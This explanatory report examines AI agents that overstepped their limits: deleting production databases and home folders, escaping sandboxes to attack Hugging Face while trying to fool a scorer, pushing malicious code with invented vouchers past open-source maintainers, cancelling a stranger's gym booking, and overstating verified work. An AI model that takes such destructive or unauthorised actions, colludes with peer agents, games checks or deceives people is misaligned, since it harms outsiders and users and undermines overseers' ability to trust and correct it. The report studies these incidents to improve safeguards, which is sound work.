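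If the agent had asked Crane before deleting the volume, and told him it meant to delete storage with a token it had found, he would presumably have refused. His complaint about the agent is therefore justified. It is less clear what he or Cursor should have done to make it ask. Crane had chosen the most capable model on offer and written safety rules into the project's settings, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. Cursor can also request approval before it runs a command, but Crane doesn't say whether he had this turned on. This omission matters because an approval request might have prevented the deletion.

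If the token had not been on the machine, the agent's request would have failed, unless the agent found another token. So the vendors are also partly right, although Crane could hardly be expected to remove a danger he didn't know about. Railway knew what its tokens allowed and, by its own account, had made the most powerful kind the easiest to create.

A 48-hour delay on API deletions would also have saved the data. The agent would still have overstepped, and the token would still have allowed the deletion, but Crane could have undone it as soon as he noticed. Railway's dashboard already had this delay, so leaving it out of the API is hard to excuse. A recent backup that Crane could restore himself would have limited the loss to the few hours of bookings made since that backup.

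Each of these changes would probably have been enough by itself. So the token Railway points to and the missing delay Crane points to were both real causes, and neither party has shown that the other's part didn't matter. Of the parties involved, Railway seems to have had the easiest fix and the best information. Crane left a working token in a file, which was an ordinary lapse that a host should expect from its customers.

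Codex's sandbox could have limited the GPT-5.6 deletions. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the standard settings for a code project let commands write only inside the project's folder. Under those settings, a command to delete the user's home folder ($HOME) would have left almost everything outside the project intact. It could still have deleted the project's own files, but not the folder that stores the code's saved history, which the sandbox protects.

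The sandbox would have protected Lemos's database if he had kept the network blocked, because the tests could not have reached a database on another machine. But a developer who works with a remote database has to connect to it at some point, and the tests could then have used that connection too. In the PocketOS case, the agent could still have found the token, because OpenAI's standard settings let an agent read most files on the computer. The network block would then have kept it from sending the token to Railway. But an agent that manages cloud servers is of little use without a network, so its user would probably have lifted the block.

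Separating the development database from the live one would have prevented the damage at Replit, and the company made that change afterwards. The user who lost 48,000 files thought he already had such a separation. He would have needed a backup on another machine, or a write restriction that checked where each link led.

Crane, Lemkin and the owner of the 48,000 files had all written instructions forbidding what their agents did. A user whose only safeguard is a written rule should therefore still expect to need a way to recover data. These cases can't show that instructions are useless, because people don't post on social media about deletions that a rule prevented.

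### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied with a list of its failings, including that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a written confession and presented it as the agent going "on the record". Many news stories led with the reply, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details reported by the chatbot.

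The Verge was right to be cautious about the reply, given how it was produced. Cursor passed the model the record of the session, which by then contained the delete command, the rules the agent was meant to follow, and a question from a user whose database had just been deleted. The model wrote a plausible answer to that text. A different model that had played no part in the decision would probably have written much the same confession if it had been given the same record and told that it had issued the command.

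The session log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, so the agent's confession adds nothing on those points. The log may not show whether the agent "guessed" before running the command, as it claimed. This matters because an agent that believed the volume belonged to staging needed better information about its target, while an agent that never considered where the volume belonged might have ignored that information too.

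In its confession, the agent also admitted to more than its evidence supports. It wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and it quoted a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a program that stores versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover the deletion, as the agent did afterwards, but the rule as quoted did not mention databases or storage. If the agent had been trying to explain the deletion, it might have pointed out this gap, but it mostly agreed with its accuser.

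Lemkin's case gives a more direct reason for doubt. Replit's agent told him, in the same contrite tone, that a rollback was impossible. It was wrong, and if he had believed it, he would have lost data that he could recover in a few steps. The agent also said in that conversation that it had "panicked", and there is no comparable way to test that claim.

Crane's post quotes the command and the agent's later explanation, but nothing the agent wrote in the minutes before the deletion. Anything it wrote then would be better evidence than the explanation, because the outcome could not have influenced it. Sottiaux's account of the home-folder deletions is easier to test, because anyone can run the same commands on a disposable machine and see which folder disappears.

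## What happened when agents acted on other organisations' systems?

In July 2026, three organisations that test AI models for hacking skills discovered that agents under test had attacked real outsiders who had not agreed to take part. In August, it became public that an AI personal assistant in ordinary use had cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list.

Unlike the PocketOS "confession", the evidence from these tests includes reasoning that the agents wrote before they acted.

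All three testers used forms of capture the flag, an exercise in which the agent must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. They had also removed filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. Hacking was part of every agent's task, so the important questions are whose systems the agents attacked and what they thought those systems were.

### Three companies in Anthropic's "simulation"

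Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

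Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. When Claude had trouble reaching the invented company, it found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. Claude's reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

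In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, a site where programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, though it hadn't known the company existed when it published the package.

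Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. When automated scanners started to install the package, Claude took them for scripted characters. It had needed an e-mail account to publish anything, and had tried several ways to get money for a phone number before it found an e-mail provider that didn't require one. Anthropic writes that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was more than an exercise, and that Claude's behaviour fell short whatever it believed.

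The third incident involved an unreleased research model. It couldn't reach its intended target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information. The third incident fits this explanation well, since the model changed its behaviour when its belief changed. Mythos 5's behaviour fits less well, because that model noticed the correct possibility but convinced itself to dismiss it.

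Anthropic writes that models that recognised a system as real and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. This explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's description of the incident reports that assumption in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two. Even if Claude believed that a real company was taking part, its only evidence that the company had agreed to was a matching name.

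The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging. But it warns against reading much into this, since the models faced different scenarios and nobody designed the incidents as a comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in late July, in which seven models attacked two simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

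According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent. Some agents left accounts and instructions on a public site, which later agents found and used.

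AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In several runs, an error in the task text also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. The error can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went beyond that scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

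In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words from its scenario and found an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It wrongly connected the project with its task and proposed a change that contained hidden malicious code. It then invented people to vouch for the change and e-mailed the two developers who maintained the project. When a stranger warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to a diagram summarising the agent's reasoning at this point, from AISI's technical report and reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay a supporting comment from its second account so that it "reads as independent feedback".

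A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The stranger had run the suspicious code to see what it did, which briefly gave the agent access to the stranger's isolated environment for testing such code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Its own security staff noticed only when unusual traffic left a test machine, and then stopped the runs within about an hour.

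AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the project. Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. It could have believed both, because a test designer could easily open accounts on a real site and pose as a developer.

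The agent timed a fake comment to look independent, which shows that it meant to deceive whoever read it. But it would have had the same reason to do this if it thought it was playing against AISI's staff, so the attempted cover-up also doesn't settle whether it knew it was tricking a stranger. Repeating the run and telling the agent outright that the developers are members of the public would be more informative.

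Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That access made the attacks possible, but it doesn't by itself explain why some agents attacked. The agents in the other 112 runs had the same access and, as far as AISI could find, took no such action.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a weakness in a program to obtain a flag.

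OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specific weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The exact wording is not public, and OpenAI left the prompt out of its own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

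OpenAI had also tried to enforce some limits technically by running the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to block internet access and keep the agents apart. The agents found flaws in a shared service for installing software, which let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

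Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

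The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the intrusion gained them nothing. They did understand that they were attacking Hugging Face. One agent described itself and its peers as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, quote an agent that made the same decision: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue."

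One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that the agents should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent welcomed this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent was also under test and had no authority to approve the action, which only Hugging Face could have done.

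A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that learned of the attack from the board and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." The information on the board was therefore enough for an agent to recognise the boundary. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Before that, an agent had broken into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, Modal, and the agents used it as a base for later attacks.

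OpenAI was late to notice that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, as Forlini recounts, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

The outside investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and let OpenAI remove confidential material from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the activity records, though apparently only as small tests.

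These weaknesses probably do not undermine the finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues worry that GPT-5.6 Sol described the agents too charitably, which would make them look less aware of wrongdoing. Agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning.

The attack's implications for models in ordinary use are less clear. The agents were allowed an unusually large amount of reasoning and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

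### A place on a gym waiting list

In the gym case, which involved no security test, Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, used an assistant built on OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, with Claude as its model. ABC News reported the story on 10 August, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) summarises it. Bird asked the agent to book a class, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym's website allowed. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved Bird to third.

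This appears to be the unapproved removal that the Australian Signals Directorate linked to specification gaming. Lu and Bengio report that Bird immediately asked the agent to undo it, without success.

Nobody had told the agent that the gym was a simulation, and nothing published suggests that it thought so. According to Lu and Bengio, the agent found that the booking system didn't check who owned a reservation, and tested this weakness by cancelling one. As with the lockout test, the test itself caused the harm. Bird may have only been asking for information, and a cautious agent could have answered by describing the flaw.

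The security company Aikido then built an imitation of the gym's booking system with the same two weaknesses. It ran 10 conversations with an OpenClaw agent using Claude Opus 4.6, and never told the agent to exploit a flaw. The one-week limit on advance bookings applied only on the website, so a request sent directly to the server could bypass it. The agent got round this limit in nine of the 10 runs, in five of them after the user's first message. In two runs, it cancelled another (invented) customer's reservation.

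The headline figure of nine in 10 refers to booking too early, the milder offence. The action that harmed another customer in Bird's case occurred in two of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 56%.

Aikido also tested only one version of OpenClaw and one application, with Claude's extended reasoning switched off. Its researchers expect that more reasoning would have led to more refusals, according to TechRepublic. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the Hugging Face agents reasoned at great length and most still didn't refuse. The test shows that Bird's experience wasn't a one-off, but not how often Claude or other agents would do the same on other services.

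### What separates these cases

A false belief that the target was simulated best explains Anthropic's third incident, in which the model stopped once it learned the target was real. Such a belief also explains much of what Mythos 5 did with the malicious package, and perhaps how it treated the open-source developers in AISI's test. Where this is the cause, giving the agent accurate information about the target could prevent the harm.

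Several of the limits were stated or assumed but not technically enforced. Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access, but the connection was open. AISI expected its agents to leave strangers alone. The gym's website displayed a one-week booking limit, but its server accepted later bookings. These limits relied on the agent to draw the right conclusion, whereas a network block or a check on the gym's server would have worked whatever the agent believed.

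At Hugging Face, most of the agents knew about the boundary and crossed it. Telling them that the company was real would have added nothing, because they had already written that it was. They attacked Hugging Face partly to hide that they had broken the rule against using other weaknesses. OpenAI had backed its limits with technical barriers, but the agents found flaws in those too.

Opus 4.7 began attacking a real company after Anthropic's prompt led it to believe the company was a simulation. Correct information might have prevented the attack at that point, but later in the same run Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued.

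## Why can an agent that reasons still misjudge whether an action is safe?

An agent can reason correctly at every step and still damage a live system, because its conclusion depends on premises it may not have checked. Suppose someone at the hotel-booking company tells an agent to free disk space, and it finds a database called "bookings-test". The agent reasons that test databases hold no guests' data and that this is a test database, so it can delete the database. But during a repair last month, a developer connected the live site to that database and never switched the site back, so deleting it takes the site down.

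Thinking more about the name won't reveal whether the live site is connected to the database. The agent might come up with more reasons for its conclusion, such as that the database is small and that the company reserves names ending in "-test" for copies, but these would only make it more confident. Listing the database's current connections would take a second and show whether the live site is among them. The agent in the lockout test made the same mistake when it trusted a settings file without checking it. Other premises concern permission, and usually only the user can confirm those.

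### Where the false premises come from

An agent working in a test environment may assume that whatever it can reach from there is also for testing. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted the production volume. The assumption is usually right, but test and live systems often share resources, such as a login service or a disk, and the agent may see no sign of this. It can check by looking up the resource with the hosting provider to see which environments use it.

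Agents also substitute one target for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal session in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent could not find them in one namespace (a named group of resources), it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running there, and forcibly removed worktrees (working copies of code). It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

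OpenAI published only its automatic monitor's summary of the session, so the agent's reasons are unknown. The agent may have reduced the request to "delete three machines". But the missing names were a warning. Someone might already have deleted those machines, they might have been in another namespace, or the user might have typed the wrong numbers. Machines 5, 6 and 7 could be the right target only if the user had mistyped, and even then the agent would have been guessing. The agent in Anthropic's log told to "cancel my job" made the same kind of guess from a similar name, and the job might have been someone else's.

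An agent can mistake a user's goal for permission to take any step towards it. In another session that OpenAI describes, a job on a remote machine could not read its files in the cloud. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of saved logins, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running, but had not agreed to this. The agent may have inferred that the user would accept any login it could find, because the job needed one to run. People often want a result without accepting every way of getting it, and this user had a good reason to object, because anyone with access to the remote machine might now be able to read the tokens. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other tokens made a similar assumption, since those tokens might have been meant for a different task.

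OpenAI blames such behaviour partly on the agent treating anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. When Anthropic's agent set out to delete "old branches" on a shared server, the user had not told it to leave the server alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. In an experiment with that paper's benchmark, removing the sentence that stated the agent's scope raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports this result as a sign that the agent matches a sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task. That may be right, but the sentence also gave the agent information, and a new employee would probably overstep more often without it too.

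A failed check is evidence that something is wrong, but an agent may treat it as another error to get past, as Anthropic's agent did when it skipped the deployment check. Suppose 2% of the booking company's deployments have a serious fault, and the check fails for 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 deployments, 18 faulty and 49 sound ones fail the check. A failed check therefore raises the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 27%, but an agent that skips the check acts as if the chance were still 2%.

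Agents can be very persistent when they meet such obstacles. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents. One described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts on a production system until it found a weakness and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) cut agents off from the internet and found that they often kept trying to install software or to reach the missing resources some other way. This persistence is useful when the obstacle comes from a typo, but harmful when somebody put it there on purpose.

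In a long session, an agent can lose the instruction that would have stopped it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a session exceeds that limit, some of the earlier text must be removed. Another of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, each handling part of a job. According to the interviewee, the sub-agents' context windows overflowed, they lost their instructions, and they deleted the user's home directory. This is one person's brief account, with no published log to support it.

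*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports a milder decline under controlled conditions. In travel-planning sessions extended past 50 steps without any correction, agents met fewer of their constraints and violated the user's explicit requirements more readily than commonsense ones. An agent that has lost a rule may have no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to look for it.

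### When should an agent ask?

An agent that can't check a premise can ask the user, but asking takes time. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking, with L and c in the same units. If the user's answer would expose the error, acting without asking is worthwhile only when

p × L < c, or equivalently p < c / L.

Suppose asking for permission takes 10 minutes and an error causes a 30-hour (1,800-minute) outage. The agent should then act without asking only if the probability of error is below 10 / 1,800, or about 0.56%. An agent that is 99% sure should still ask, because a 1% chance of losing 1,800 minutes is an average loss of 18 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes to ask.

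The threshold depends heavily on what the agent is about to do. With the cost of asking fixed at 10 minutes, and with illustrative losses:

| If the action is wrong | Loss | Act without asking if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| The user restores an edited file | 2 minutes | No limit |
| A service goes down for an hour | 60 minutes | 16.7% |
| A service goes down for 30 hours | 1,800 minutes | 0.56% |
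| 200 guests can't log in for half an hour | 6,000 minutes | 0.17% |

An agent that asked before every edit would waste its user's time, but deleting storage without asking would be reckless.

Checking often takes much less time than asking. If a six-second query would reveal the error, c falls to 0.1 minutes, and the threshold for a 30-hour outage falls to about 0.006%. The agent should then run the query unless it is more than 99.99% sure the action is safe. Asking is worth less when the user is likely to approve a mistake. If the user would catch only half of the errors, asking prevents half of the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 1.1%.

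At an error rate of 0.1%, well within the 0.56% limit, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making at least one error. On average it will make one error and lose 30 hours, which is still less than the roughly 167 hours it would take to ask all 1,000 times. But the company should plan for the outage, and a company that could not survive one can't rely on the average. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 actions below 1%, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

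Often one person saves 10 minutes by not being asked, and someone else bears the loss. A 30-hour outage counts as 1,800 minutes in the calculation above, but if 50 customers each lose 30 hours, the loss is 90,000 minutes and the threshold falls to about 0.011%. Agents rarely know how many people depend on a system, and PocketOS's agent had little reason to think of drivers collecting rental cars. Some objections also can't be measured in minutes. Bird's agent cancelled someone's place on the gym's waiting list, and that person had a claim to the place, however little time they lost.

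The figure of 63% assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. If all 1,000 actions rest on one premise that has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of any error is only 0.1%, but if the premise is false, all 1,000 actions go wrong together. The average number of errors is one in both cases, but occasional single errors are much easier to recover from than a thousand at once. In the case of the deleted home directory, for example, thousands of sub-agents lost their instructions in the same way. Asking is also more valuable when actions share a premise, because one answer can protect all of them.

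The calculation also needs a reliable value for p, and an agent's stated confidence may not be one. OpenAI lists overstated confidence among the more common, usually minor, kinds of misbehaviour it has seen in coding agents. In one internal session, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, though its own reasoning contradicted this. When the user challenged the claim, the agent found that the script had been given the expected answer. A track record would be better evidence, but a company would need to see about 540 similar actions without an error before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.56%.

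### Does more reasoning make agents safer?

More reasoning helps most clearly when the model already has the facts and needs to combine them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether models respond safely when they have to piece together a harmful request from a long text. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it increased the safety score from 27.0% at low to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. However, the test covered written responses, and in the "bookings-test" example the crucial fact was missing from the agent's text.

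*Sanzaru* (2026) is a test in which agents holding different information have to coordinate before they act. Its results depended on how much the model could think:

- With thinking switched off, teams running on the model Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 runs and took a wrong action in 97.
- With thinking capped at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), success rose to 30.6%. Wrong actions also rose, to 109, as more teams acted before time ran out.
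- With no cap, success reached 59.7%. Nobody acted in another 51 runs, so at most 36 can have ended in a wrong action.

In the test, a little thinking made the teams of agents bolder, and a lot of thinking made them much more accurate. The test covered only one model at three levels of thinking, and the agents could get the missing facts from one another. But an agent that mistakes a database for a test copy may not realise that it is missing anything.

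An agent can also rely on its reasoning when it should check. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures that occurred with thinking switched on. In one, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning instead of running code, and confidently gave a wrong answer. In another, it concluded, without trying to open an online document, that the document was inaccessible. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

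*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether thinking harder stops unneeded actions. The researchers gave coding agents 200 bug reports for problems that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases. In many sessions the agent never tried to reproduce the bug, and in some it realised that the bug was fixed but edited the code anyway.

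Raising the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-5.4 mini, through four levels increased the share of tasks in which it correctly held back from 61.5% to 65.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues call this no significant effect, but with only four levels, even a perfectly steady rise would fall short of the usual standard for significance in their trend test. The improvement is small in any case. In their main experiment, the same model at the highest effort held back in 60.5% of cases. That is 5.3 points lower than the 65.8% measured at the same setting, a bigger difference than the 4.3-point improvement from raising the effort.

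Changing the instructions made a much bigger difference. When Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and to make no change if there was nothing to fix, it left the code unchanged in 88.5% of cases. When they told it only to reproduce the bug first, the figure fell to 47.5%. So the agent needed to know that leaving the code alone counted as success, as well as being told to check.

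The better instruction also made the agent fail to act more often when it should have. Gloaguen and colleagues tested bugs that someone had fixed only partly or wrongly, so the agent still needed to change the code. GPT-5.4 mini already left the code alone in 77.3% of these cases, and the instruction raised this to 93.6%. It seems to have made the agent more reluctant to act without making it better at telling working code from broken code. The experiment concerns unneeded edits, which a programmer can usually reverse, and an agent might be more careful before deleting a database.

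*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests 12 models on 144 higher-stakes scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents. Telling agents they may quit a task substantially improved safety, with little loss of helpfulness. This agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents need to know that stopping is acceptable. However, an agent that quits gives up the whole task, and under the ask-or-act rule it would often ask one specific question instead.

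Two experiments on models' choices suggest that thinking can change a model's general caution without improving its judgement. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measures how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. No model consistently improved on both when it thought more. Three became more inclined to comply too readily, and a fourth became more inclined to refuse. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that more thinking reduced several models' bias towards protecting a particular subject first, but the bias did not vary consistently with the amount of thinking. Neither experiment involved agents acting on live systems.

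### Can reasoning justify an unsafe action?

Jiang and Tang argue that an agent that reasons can still misjudge whether an action is safe. They gave agents goals that conflicted with a rule, such as reaching Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. In one session, the agent searched every rail route and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It then reasoned that the policy would lead to failure and that it must "book a flight as an exception". When the task wasn't urgent, the agent again found no permitted route, but it explained this and stopped.

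Jiang and Tang then asked agents to criticise their own plans for possible violations before acting. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pressure reduced the share of constraints met by 0.166 without self-criticism and by 0.180 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that reasoning accelerates violations, but the difference is tiny, and for Qwen3-32B the reduction was slightly smaller with self-criticism (0.122 compared with 0.130). They also used GPT-4o to score how far each agent, including GPT-4o itself, was rationalising. Their results give good reason to doubt that self-criticism solves the problem, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

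*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also found a small effect in the same direction. It tested whether agents could resist temptation over many turns, comparing agents that had to deliberate with agents that could choose whether to. Requiring deliberation raised the odds of failure by 10%. When agents that had to deliberate failed, they also gave different reasons, citing costs and benefits more and impulse less.

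An agent's persuasive reasons can mislead anyone reviewing what it does, so Anthropic hides its explanations from the classifier that reviews the agent's actions.

Agents can also recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. Depending on the model, they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least 25%. Some later judged their own actions unethical. One encouraging result is that at least one model broke none of the constraints under the same pressure.

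*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for an explanation inside three mid-sized models. The researchers presented the same scenario in two ways, asking a model either to judge a proposed action or to choose the next one. In some cases the model judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. The information needed to recognise the danger was still present inside the model when it chose, so a loss of that information does not explain the choice.

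Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push their judgement towards "block". This shifted their choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration aimed directly at the choice. If models in real use work the same way, training an agent to recognise danger may do little to change what it does. But in one of the three models, a change large enough to flip the written verdict from "allow" to "block" also strongly shifted the choice of action, so having an agent state a verdict before it acts may still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues measured which action each model preferred in a simulated workspace, so it is uncertain how often such a model would carry out an action it had just said should be blocked.

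Reasoning can also worsen an agent's judgment when it builds on false information. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compares four models with thinking on and off while attackers manipulate what the agents read. Thinking made all four more vulnerable to false material in the codebase and in the results of tool calls, apparently because the agents treated both as fact. It did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the false material was elsewhere in the environment. These were deliberate attacks, but an outdated settings file could mislead an agent similarly.

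### Will better models check more?

Agents can already check whether a change is needed. Gloaguen and colleagues made checking harder by removing the code's history and leaving the agent to install the software it needed. GPT-5.4 mini still correctly made no change in 85.0% of cases when told that it could do so, compared with 52.5% without that instruction. The researchers suspect that this gap comes from training, which consists mostly of tasks that require a change. If so, developers could add tasks in which the right answer is to check and do nothing.

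Greater reasoning effort sometimes leads to more checking, too. Zeng and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of one model, Kimi-K3. With more effort, it took more steps on programming tasks, while on customer-service tasks it took about the same number and thought longer between them. Its reasoning could also shift from working things out to looking things up and verifying them. An agent would need to make that shift in the "bookings-test" example, but a longer session doesn't guarantee that it checks the premise that matters.

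OpenAI's tests give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more careful. OpenAI tested whether its agents could complete a task without overwriting someone else's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, better than the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra (0.81) and Luna (0.73). But its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious and relied on training for GPT-5.6.

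OpenAI also replayed the openings of internal coding sessions with both models and found that GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though it says the absolute rates were low. It suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates effort from other causes, so this explanation is a plausible guess. If it is right, the same trait that helps an agent finish a hard task also makes it less likely to stop when it should.

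OpenAI says its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in its tests, including unauthorised transactions and data loss. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also found Astra more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that agents don't inevitably become more reckless as they become more capable.

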